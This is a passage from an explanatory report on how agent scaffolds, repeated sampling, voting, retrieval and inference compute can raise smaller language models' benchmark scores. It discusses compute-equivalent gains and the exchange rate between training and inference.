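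*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with four ways of organising several agents, in 180 configurations with the same tools and token budgets. Adding agents brought little benefit, or made results worse, once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. A central coordinator greatly improved results on financial analysis, which divides into parallel parts, but every multi-agent design did worse than a single agent on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last.

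The 45% figure is an average tendency and doesn't hold everywhere. On GAIA Level 2, Opus 4.7 scored 55.8% with ReAct and at least 14 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater, though the second scaffold's different tools may account for part of the gain.

### The weakest model gained most in HarnessX

The Darwin Agent Team's *HarnessX* (2026) reports the clearest advantage for weak models. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the scaffolds of three other models over up to 15 rounds, changing prompts, tools, memory and control flow. The tests were GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), WebShop (online shopping) and τ³-Bench (customer-service conversations). The table shows the starting score, the best score in any round and the gain in points. For τ³-Bench, the scores are averages over three domains.

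| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 53.0% → 97.0% (+44.0) | 76.9% → 97.8% (+20.9) | 83.6% → 94.8% (+11.2) |
| GAIA | 20.3% → 37.4% (+17.1) | 73.8% → 73.8% (0.0) | 73.8% → 83.5% (+9.7) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23.6% → 41.8% (+18.2) | 45.5% → 63.6% (+18.2) | 76.4% → 87.3% (+10.9) |
| WebShop | 36.0% → 49.0% (+13.0) | 55.0% → 73.0% (+18.0) | 60.0% → 76.0% (+16.0) |
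| τ³-Bench | 93.5% → 94.6% (+1.1) | 76.2% → 90.7% (+14.5) | 89.6% → 95.0% (+5.4) |

Qwen3.5-9B gained most on ALFWorld and GAIA and tied for most on SWE-bench Verified. It gained least on WebShop and τ³-Bench, and on τ³-Bench it started with the highest score. Here too, the comparison depends on how gains are measured. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-9B closed 24% of its headroom, GPT-5.4 33% and Sonnet 4.6 46%, so the stronger models gained more by this measure. The odds of success rose by nearly the same factor for all three, between 2.1 and 2.3.

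All these gains are probably overestimates. Each score is the best from many rounds, measured on the same tasks that Opus 4.6 used to improve the scaffolds, and a task counts as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. Later rounds could also undo progress. GPT-5.4's GAIA score fell from 73.8% to 49.5% by the last round.

*HarnessX* also proposes a "scaffolding ceiling", where a small model's own reasoning becomes the limit once the scaffold supplies the right tools and information, and further changes to the scaffold can't help. Qwen3.5-9B levelled off at about 37% on GAIA and 49% on WebShop. Training the model's weights alongside the scaffold raised the best scores to 41.7% and 54.0%.

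A limit of this kind must exist, but a plateau doesn't show where it is. GPT-5.4 also plateaued on GAIA, at 73.8%, because it was using one scaffold for every task. *HarnessX* then had Opus 4.6 develop several scaffolds and send each task to the most suitable one, and GPT-5.4's score rose to 87.4% with the same weights. *HarnessX* does not report the same experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, so part of that model's "ceiling" may also come from the method used to search for better scaffolds.

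### Does the peak move with difficulty?

One idea could reconcile many of these results. Let *k* be a model's capability, *d* the difficulty of a task and *h* the help a scaffold gives, all on the scale of log-odds. With σ as the logistic function, the gain is

G = σ(k − d + h) − σ(k − d).

Suppose a model of capability *k* has log-odds *k* − *d* of solving a task of difficulty *d*, and a scaffold adds *h* to those log-odds. The scaffold then raises the success rate most when *k* = *d* − *h*/2. For example, a scaffold that triples the odds would most help a model that starts at about 37%, adding 27 percentage points. On a harder task, a model must be more capable to start at 37%, so the gain peaks at a higher capability. The compounding-error model in the previous section implies the same for longer tasks.

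The idea explains why *HarnessX* and Lin and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about weak models on SWE-bench Verified. The weakest model in *HarnessX*, Qwen3.5-9B, started at 23.6%, close to the two models in the middle of Lin and colleagues' range, and gained about as much as those two. *HarnessX* tested no model that started near zero, as Qwen3-32B did in Lin and colleagues' study, so it could not have found the range where gains rise with the strength of the base model.

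The next table orders the tests from easy to hard, using each study's highest starting score as a rough measure of difficulty. "Weakest" means the lowest starting score on that test. For GAIA in Starace's study, the starting score is the ReAct score.

| Study and test | Highest start | Weakest model (start) | Model with the largest gain (start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho, HEAT-24 | 95.8% | Qwen3.5 2B (0.0%) | Qwen3.5 2B (0.0%) |
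| *HarnessX*, τ³-Bench | 93.5% | GPT-5.4 (76.2%) | GPT-5.4 (76.2%) |
| *HarnessX*, ALFWorld | 83.6% | Qwen3.5-9B (53.0%) | Qwen3.5-9B (53.0%) |
| Starace, GAIA Level 1 | 83.0% | Haiku 4.5 (45.9%) | Sonnet 4.6 (66.0%) |
| *HarnessX*, SWE-bench Verified | 76.4% | Qwen3.5-9B (23.6%) | Qwen3.5-9B (23.6%) and GPT-5.4 (45.5%) |
| Starace, GAIA Level 2 | 76.4% | Haiku 4.5 (31.4%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (69.4%) or Opus 4.7 (55.8%), depending on the defect |
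| Lin et al., SWE-bench Verified | 74.2% | Qwen3-32B (3.6%) | Qwen3-235B (20.7%) |
| *HarnessX*, GAIA | 73.8% | Qwen3.5-9B (20.3%) | Qwen3.5-9B (20.3%) |
| Lin et al., MCP-Atlas | 61.0% | Qwen3-32B (3.6%) | GPT-OSS-120B (28.0%) |
| *HarnessX*, WebShop | 60.0% | Qwen3.5-9B (36.0%) | GPT-5.4 (55.0%) |
| Hu et al., ProgramBench | about 45% | Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-R1 | the newest models (43% to 45%) |
| Hu et al., SWE-bench Pro | about 34% for DeepSeek | Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-Max; middling DeepSeek models |
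| Lin et al., SkillsBench | 25.6% | Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B (both 0.0%) | Haiku 4.5 (5.8%) |

Most of the results in the table fit this pattern. The weakest model gains most on the easiest tests, and a stronger model usually gains most on the harder ones. Most of the largest gains also came from models with starting scores between 20% and 56%, a range that includes the example's 37%.

The results that don't fit the formula show that difficulty alone doesn't predict the gain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro started at 33.7% on SWE-bench Pro, almost exactly where the formula predicts the largest gain, and gained almost nothing. Sonnet 4.6 started at similar scores on SWE-bench Verified in two studies, 73.2% and 76.4%, but gained 2.8 points in one and 10.9 in the other. Part of that difference comes from *HarnessX*'s more generous scoring, and part probably comes from its wider changes to the scaffold. The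 help *h* evidently varies with the model and the scaffold. It is small when the model already does what the scaffold recommends, and can be negative when the model can't follow the scaffold, as when Haiku had to carry out a fixed plan.

The idea is also easy to fit to results after the fact, because almost any pattern can look like one side of a peak. Starace's study is a fairer test because it used the same models and scaffolds at two difficulty levels that GAIA's creators had set in advance. With the defective runs excluded, Opus 4.7's gap between scaffolds grew from 3 points at Level 1 to 28 at Level 2, as expected for a strong model if the peak moves. With those runs counted as failures, the gap grew only from 13 to 14 points.

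### None of these studies isolates training compute

All of these comparisons rank models by capability. Hu and colleagues compared successive releases, which differ in more than scale. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of the Claude models. Cho's two models with about 2 billion parameters behaved quite differently from each other.

The closest comparison by scale is in Lin and colleagues' study, which tested two models from the same family and generation, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-235B has seven times as many parameters, but it uses only 22 billion of them for each token, while Qwen3-32B uses all 32 billion. If Alibaba trained both on the same amount of text, the usual formula gives Qwen3-235B about 30% less training compute. Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and Qwen3-32B gained 4.4, so the model with less training compute would have gained more.

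## When can a scaffold lift a small model to the level of a large one?

In *HarnessX*, tuning the scaffold raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on simulated household tasks above the score that Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, achieved without tuning. On SWE-bench Verified, the small model remained far behind even after tuning.

A scaffold can raise a small model to the level of a large one when it supplies what the small model lacks, such as a reliable check on its answers, a division of the work into easy steps, relevant facts or a ready-made procedure. In most of the comparisons below, the large model does not get the same help, so a small model that catches up may fall behind again once both have it.

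### Many attempts and a reliable checker

In repeated sampling, a scaffold asks a model the same question many times and keeps an answer that passes a check. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a given problem on only 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Applying the same calculation to an average over a whole test can mislead. A model that solves half of the problems 4% of the time and the other half never also averages 2%, but it is expected to solve only 49% of the problems at least once in 100 attempts at each.

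Repeated sampling can make a small model likely to solve a problem, but only if the model occasionally succeeds in a single attempt. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On competitive programming problems, the coverage of Google's Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On competition mathematics, the coverage of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model rose from 0.27% to 57%, though some of that rise may be luck, since only the final answer counted. None of the eight Pythia models solved any of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained less code.

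Within a model family, the coverage curves had similar shapes when plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts. A smaller model therefore needed roughly a fixed multiple of the larger model's attempts to reach the same coverage.

The study's best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of them in one attempt and 56% in 250 attempts, while the best system of the time solved 43% in one attempt. Five attempts were enough to beat stronger models at a lower price. They solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same scaffold solved 26.7% for $51. But the checker in these comparisons was the benchmark's own grading tests, and a developer facing a new bug rarely has such tests in advance.

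Without a checker, most of the benefit of extra attempts disappeared. On competition mathematics, Llama-3-8B's coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick the right answer by voting and with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the accuracy of the best method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

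### A few wrong answers that pass can spoil the result

Suppose a checker passes every right answer but also a share *f* of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

This is Bayes' theorem, which *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies in the same way to filtering training data. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so more attempts at a given problem cannot make an accepted answer more trustworthy.

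| Chance that one attempt is right | Accepted answers that are right, if 1% of wrong answers pass | If 5% pass | If 20% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 29% | 9% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 83% |

If a small model is right on 2% of attempts and its checker passes 5% of wrong answers, it gets an answer accepted after about 15 attempts on average, but that answer is right only 29% of the time. A large model that is right half of the time on its first attempt does better without a checker. For 90% of its accepted answers to be right, the small model would need a checker that passes only about one wrong answer in 440.

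Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in practice. They had models of different strengths write short Python programs, accepted those that passed a benchmark's original tests, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on them. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

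The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted programs failed the hidden tests. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The formula predicts a higher failure rate for weaker models even if the checker is equally likely to pass a wrong program from any model, so the higher rate alone does not show that weak models make mistakes that are harder to catch. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

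Wrong programs that pass the check also limit how many attempts are worth making. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in that analysis, even when computation was free. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

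Recent measurements suggest that 5% is too low for some agent tasks. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), the built-in checkers of three web-browsing benchmarks had false positive rates consistently above 20%, measured against a more careful automatic checker.

Checkers also reject correct answers. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked models to write checkers for agents' work. The checkers GPT-6 Astra wrote rejected 545 of 1,566 correct results, or 35%. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checkers of a new programming benchmark, of which 24 made the checkers reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the model for all but one of the 28.

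False rejections do less damage than false acceptances, because the model can try again. They still matter if the checker makes both kinds of mistake. For the 2% model, if a checker that passes 5% of wrong answers also rejects 35% of right ones, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 29% to 21%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proposes measuring a checker's errors in a small pilot before deciding how to divide computation between attempts and checks.

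Formal mathematics meets the condition best, because a proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs. Once someone has stated a theorem correctly in Lean, a small model can keep trying to prove it until the budget runs out. Problems such as factoring a number also qualify, because multiplying the factors confirms the answer. Ordinary programming qualifies only to the extent that the tests cover what the program must do. Research reports and most office work have no comparable check.

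### Combining attempts without a checker

A model can sometimes make better use of its own attempts than a vote does. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote 16 solutions to a problem. The scaffold then drew 16 random groups of four solutions and asked the model to write an improved solution from each group. These 16 new solutions replaced the old ones, and the process repeated until the model had produced ten sets. The scaffold took the final answer from a random member of the last set, without using a checker or a vote.

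The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion parameters. Majority voting used the same budget of 160 solutions per problem.

| Test | One attempt | Majority vote | Recursive self-aggregation | Gain over one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-25 (contest mathematics) | 43.9% | 68.3% | 73.2% | 29.3 |
| HMMT-25 (contest mathematics) | 27.2% | 35.0% | 47.6% | 20.4 |
| Reasoning Gym, games | 53.9% | 65.2% | 69.0% | 15.1 |
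| Reasoning Gym, cognition and visual puzzles | 42.3% | 46.1% | 52.0% | 9.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 49.6% | not tested | 56.7% | 7.1 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 41.9% | 48.2% | 47.4% | 5.5 |

With this method, the small model performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini (released in January 2025) set to high effort. It also matched DeepSeek-R1, which has about 670 billion parameters. Neither of the larger models used the method. The two mathematics tests have only 30 problems each, although the scores are averages over four runs.

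The final score approached a ceiling, the share of problems that at least one of the 16 solutions got right. On the mathematics tests, that share stayed fairly stable from round to round, so the method seems mostly to have spread right answers through the group rather than solved problems that every earlier attempt had got wrong. This works if the model can recognise good reasoning more often than it can produce it. The method suits contest problems because a failed attempt may still contain useful steps. It suits questions of fact less, and on SuperGPQA it did slightly worse than a vote.

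The same method also raised a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, from 37.8% to 59.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles. In *Position*, a paper on AI governance, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) cite the 4-billion-parameter model's result as evidence that smaller models can emulate larger ones "within limits", but they expect complex scaffolds with many tools to favour strong models.

### A million easy steps with a vote on each

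Voting works much better on a single easy step than on a whole solution. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models working alone had solved the puzzle reliably only with up to five or six disks.

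Their system, MAKER, made a separate call to the model for every move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold repeated the call until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability *p*, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer (the worst case), the vote is right with probability

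1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

The chance of finishing a task without an error is the chance of getting each step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. A model that is right on 99.9% of calls has practically no chance of finishing a million steps without an error if it is called once per step. Calling it repeatedly at each step until one answer leads by two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

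Each vote must cover a small step. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, the expected cost would be more than 10,000 times higher by the same equations, because two long sequences would rarely both be free of errors.

Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini, a cheap model without built-in reasoning, and required a lead of three votes. The run took more than three million calls and made no errors. In preliminary tests, relatively small models without built-in reasoning had made about as few errors per step as more advanced reasoning models, so paying for a stronger model would have had little benefit. They estimate that their choice saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. They projected an even lower cost for gpt-oss-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, but did not use it because the service that ran it was less reliable.

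The equations assume independent errors, but a few steps were unusually error-prone for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The scaffold reduced this problem by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since long answers often came from confused reasoning. Discarding these answers lowered the average error rate only slightly, but it made two wrong votes on the same step much less common.

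Sinha and colleagues found that combining parallel outputs from a smaller model did not make up for its size. MAKER's result may differ because it starts every call afresh, while their models carried a growing record of earlier turns. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect success, showing that sound checks between steps can keep the error rate near zero however long the chain is. But its theorems assume that the checks are never confidently wrong, and a vote can be confidently wrong.

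People did much of the work that usually makes a long task hard, by supplying the strategy, deciding what counted as one step, choosing what information to pass on and writing the prompts. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, so the experiment shows reliable execution, not the discovery of a solution. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, models also chose how to split the problem, with promising results. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether most important problems can be split in this way.

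Copying fields from thousands of forms into a database and applying a fixed rule to every row of a table both come close to meeting the condition. Software repair does not, because it requires finding the fault first. Two correct repairs also rarely match word for word, so a simple vote would treat them as different answers.

### Facts that the model can look up

Large models store more facts than small ones, and a search tool can supply some of the facts a small model lacks. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) tested ten models on 14,000 questions about people, places and works, using Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least-known subjects, GPT-Neo with 20 billion parameters scored 16% and GPT-3 (davinci-003) scored 19%.

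The researchers then added one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph to each question. With retrieval, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo outperformed GPT-3 without it, both on the least-known subjects and on the whole test. Retrieval also raised GPT-3's score by 7 points, so the small model was ahead only when GPT-3 had no retrieval. On popular subjects, retrieval sometimes made large models worse, because a misleading paragraph could cause errors on questions they answered correctly without it.

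In a variant of the experiment, each model wrote its own background paragraph before answering. This helped GPT-3 considerably and the small models hardly at all. Facts from outside therefore substitute for scale, while prompting a model to recall facts helps larger models more, because a model can only recall what it has learned.

Small models can also fail to use the facts they receive. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters by giving them passages that were certain to contain the answer. On questions they could not answer without a passage, the models below 7 billion parameters still failed 85% to 100% of the time. In most of these failures, the model generated irrelevant text instead of using the passage.

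This is hard to reconcile with the success of GPT-Neo 2.7B. The earlier study's methods may partly explain the difference. GPT-Neo's prompt included 15 example questions while GPT-3's included none, and an output counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it. Pandey also looked separately at questions the models could not already answer, which is a stricter test of whether retrieval helps.

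*Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found a similar boundary in research assistance. Small models with good retrieval approached larger systems on questions answerable by citing a source, but size still mattered for complex reasoning. Long or irrelevant passages also hurt small models more than large ones. Weighing ten conflicting studies does not fit the condition, but looking up a company's leave policy or a pump's part number does, provided that the search finds the right passage and the model is large enough to read it reliably.

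### A procedure written by a stronger model

A strong model can also work out how to solve a type of problem and leave instructions or code for a weaker one. *AI4AI at Test-Time* tested this on questions about what people in a story know, believe or want. A builder model received 195 sample questions with answers and wrote a scaffold, which the researchers ran on a full set of 3,900 questions. They did 72 runs with different builders, 57 of them for GPT-5.4-mini.

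GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% without a scaffold and an average of 76.3% with one. The best scaffold raised its score to 91.2%, far above the 61.9% that the larger GPT-5.4 scored without a scaffold. The table shows how the four tests differed.

| Test | GPT-5.4-mini alone | With scaffolds by GPT-5.5 | With a human-designed scaffold | Answers that came from code or fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 50.3% | 100.0% | 95% | 94% |
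| Hi-ToM | 56.9% | 80.3% | 87% | 51% |
| MMToM-QA | 41.2% | 84.2% | 98% | 44% |
| MuMA-ToM | 46.9% | 85.7% | 96% | 36% |

The last column is an average over the 18 runs that recorded where each answer came from. In BigToM, the answer usually depends on whether a character saw something change, so a few rules can settle nearly every question. The best scaffold overall answered 86% of all questions without calling GPT-5.4-mini. Another never called it and scored 87.9%. In such cases, a program written by a large model answers most or all of the questions, and the small model has not become better at the task. The program may also depend on the fixed wording of the test and fail on ordinary conversation.

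Across the 18 runs, scaffolds that moved more of the work into code scored higher (correlation 0.72). Stronger builders tended to write more such code, so the correlation may partly reflect other strengths of their scaffolds. The choice of builder mattered far more than in Lin and colleagues' study of who writes the scaffold, with average scores ranging from 56.3% for scaffolds built by Grok-0.1 to 87.5% for those built by GPT-5.5. But a large gain did not require a stronger builder. GPT-5.4-mini gained 17 to 22 points from scaffolds it wrote itself, compared with 27 to 31 from those by other builders.

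The same five builders also wrote scaffolds for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started at 76.1%. It gained 11.0 points on average, compared with 26.2 for GPT-5.4-mini, so the gap between the two models shrank from 27 points to 12. Almost all of Gemini's gain came from BigToM. The scaffolds often slightly lowered its scores on tests it already did well on.

The paper concludes that such scaffolds can replace a model's own ability on structured sub-problems but do so much less on the hardest ones. With the eight strongest scaffolds, GPT-5.4-mini answered 99.9% of the simplest Hi-ToM questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 70.0% on questions with four levels of nesting, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dan thinks an object is. It was also low, at 68.0%, on one type of MMToM-QA question, which asks the model to infer someone's goal from a few actions.

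Part of that shortfall comes from the automatic builders, which missed procedures that GPT-5.4-mini could follow, even on the harder tests. The human-designed scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini to 93.9% overall and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 94.1%, nearly closing the gap between them. Both scores are close to the maximum, though, so harder questions might have separated the models again.

Having a strong model write a procedure for a small model saves work when many cases follow the same rules, as in checking benefit claims or sorting customer requests. This doesn't help with a new research problem, because the strong model would have to solve most of it before writing the instructions.

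## How much training compute can inference and enhancements replace?

With a good scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 running without one on questions about what people in a story believe. To put such results in a common unit, researchers ask how much more training compute the bare model would have needed to score as well. With P(C, E) again standing for performance with training compute C and enhancement E, the compute-equivalent gain is the factor *k* for which

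P(kC, 0) = P(C, E).

If *k* is 5, the enhancement is worth as much on that test as five times the training compute.

The PaLM models, for example, were all trained on 780 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their parameters. On GSM8K, PaLM 62B scored 29.9% with chain-of-thought, while PaLM 540B scored 17.9% without it. The larger model had 8.7 times the training compute and still did worse, so *k* is above 8.7 for PaLM 62B. The exact value is unknown because no PaLM model reached 29.9% without chain-of-thought.

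### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues were the first to apply this measure to a broad range of enhancements. Instead of running experiments, they searched published results for cases where a smaller model with an enhancement matched or beat a larger one without it, then divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's. Most of the enhancements were equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 5, and some by more than 20. Some enhancements required fine-tuning, which usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. The table shows a few of the estimates.

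| Enhancement and test | Smaller model | Larger model | *k* | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt, SuperGLUE (language understanding) | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B | over 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Solved examples in the prompt, PhysicalQA (everyday physics) | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 13B | about 2 | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought, GSM8K | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B | about 9 | up to 10 times |
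| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions, HumanEval (programming) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | over 10 | about 80 times |
| A trained verifier that picks from 100 solutions, GSM8K | GPT-3 6B | GPT-3 175B | over 26 | about 200 times |

These figures are probably too high. Researchers who publish a new method tend to choose tests on which it does well. PaLM 540B was also trained on little text for its size, so a better-trained model of that scale would have been harder to beat. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the chain-of-thought estimate with data from newer models, they got smaller gains.

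The survey is least informative about agent scaffolds. A model without a scaffold can't browse the web or run code, however much compute went into its training, so on many agent tasks no value of *k* satisfies the equation. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing two scaffolds instead, but found little data for this. They also suspected that the gains from enhancements don't simply multiply when the enhancements are combined, but couldn't test it.

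### Why *k* at one scale need not hold at another

Chain-of-thought slightly lowered PaLM 8B's GSM8K score. Taken at face value, the scores imply that *k* was below 1 at 8 billion parameters and above 8.7 at 62 billion.

Suppose that a bare model's score rises by *b* points for every tenfold increase in training compute. An enhancement that adds G(C) points then has

log₁₀ k = G(C) / b.

On this assumption, *k* stays the same across scales only if the gain in points does. It also depends on *b*, which does not depend on the enhancement. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* puts *b* at about 12 points on GPQA Diamond, for models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 17 points on a set of competition mathematics problems. A 12-point gain would therefore be equivalent to ten times the training compute on the first test and about five times on the second. If extra training barely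 helps on a test, *k* becomes very large. Davidson and colleagues used this formula to estimate *k* for a combination of fine-tuning on scientific text and majority voting. They got 6 on GSM8K and 1.2 million on MATH, a harder test, and called some of these estimates implausibly high.

Real scores follow an S-shaped curve more closely than a straight line. If every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, an enhancement that triples the odds has the same *k* at every scale. It adds fewer points near the top of a test, as in the earlier example, but is still worth as much training compute.

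Reversing the definition gives the training compute that an enhancement saves at a given score. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) does this for training methods and writes the saving as a function of C, since it can change with scale. A PaLM model with chain-of-thought would need between 8 and 62 billion parameters to match bare PaLM 540B on GSM8K, which would cut training compute by a factor of between 9 and 68. That range would be a badly wrong estimate of the value of chain-of-thought for PaLM 8B.

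A controlled experiment shows the dependence on scale more clearly, although it changes the weights and so isn't an enhancement as defined here. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on answers from a single larger model, training one version of each on plain answers and the other on answers with reasoning. The table shows how many times larger a plain-answer model would have to be to match the reasoning model, based on interpolation between the tested sizes.

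| Size of reasoning model | Mathematics, open answers | General, open answers | General, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 2.2 | 3.6 | below 1 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 6.3 | about 1 |
| 3 billion | over 4.6 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| 7 billion | over 2 | over 2 | over 2 |

On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, reasoning was equivalent to a larger increase in model size for the 3-billion-parameter model than for the smaller ones. On general questions with open answers, the equivalent increase was largest at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, the experiment shows only that reasoning was equivalent to more than doubling the model's size, because the largest model tested without reasoning had 14 billion parameters.

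### About tenfold for early reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates *k* for the first commercial reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their estimated pre-training compute. Based on this curve, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pre-training compute to match the GPQA Diamond score of o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. Across several tests and pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

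Only part of this gain comes from inference, because reasoning models also have different weights. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could separate the two effects by assuming that the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. Reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Their effects multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain would be a factor of about 3.2 from each. Longer thinking multiplied the number of output tokens by 10 to 20.

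The estimate also varies by test. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a *k* four times as high on a mock mathematics olympiad as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Epoch AI calls its figures highly uncertain because the developers have not confirmed which models share a base and the curves are based on few data points.

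### The exchange rate between training and inference

The compute-equivalent gain leaves out the compute needed to run an enhancement. In the survey's verifier example, the 6-billion-parameter model used about seven times as much inference compute per question as a single answer from the 175-billion-parameter model. Boizard and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter reasoning model beat their 14-billion-parameter plain-answer model on open-ended mathematics, 55.4% to 53.6%. But reasoning models wrote at least seven times as many tokens as plain-answer models of the same size, so each answer from the 3-billion-parameter model took about as much compute as a plain answer from a 21-billion-parameter model. At equal inference compute, plain-answer models were at or near the best available result in most comparisons. Reasoning models reached that level only on open-ended tasks and with at least 7 billion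 parameters.

In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson proposed a rule of thumb that Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats. Each technique can reduce either training or inference compute by about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) if the other increases by somewhat more than that. When AlphaCode, a programming model, generated more candidate solutions, about 30 times the inference compute made up for a tenfold cut in training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations of techniques to save two or three orders of magnitude at most, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other. They made an exception for tasks whose solutions are easy to check reliably, where a million times the inference compute might replace a thousandfold increase in training compute.

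Training compute and inference compute can replace each other only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude according to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*. The combinations that reach a given score form a rough L when training compute is plotted against inference compute. More of one can make up for less of the other near the corner, but along either arm, adding more of one hardly reduces the need for the other.

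*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell et al., 2024) tested the exchange on mathematics questions. Suppose that a developer can either make a model *M* times larger or keep the small model and multiply its inference compute by *m*, for the same total compute. If *R* is the number of inference tokens over the model's lifetime for each token of pre-training, the two options cost the same when

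m = M + 3(M − 1) / R.

The 3 is there because training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference. Snell and colleagues compared a small model with one about 14 times larger. At an *R* of 0.16, the small model could use about 258 times its normal inference compute. At 0.79 the factor was about 63, and at 22 it was only about 16. The factor shrinks because the extra thinking uses compute on every answer, and a heavily used model gives many answers.

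The small model used its extra inference compute to revise its answers or to run a search guided by a second model that scored the steps. The larger model answered once. On easy and medium questions, or with a low *R*, extra inference usually helped more than extra parameters. On questions that the small model could almost never solve, or with a high *R*, the larger model usually did better. As with repeated sampling, extra inference helps little when the chance of success is close to zero.

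Better search methods have since improved the exchange rate for small models. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters scored higher on MATH-500 than one with 405 billion. The small model too relied on a second model to score its reasoning, so the result required more than 1 billion parameters in total. The best search method depended on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, likewise found that no method was always best in tests of eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters. An exchange rate measured with one method is therefore a lower bound on how much training compute inference can replace.

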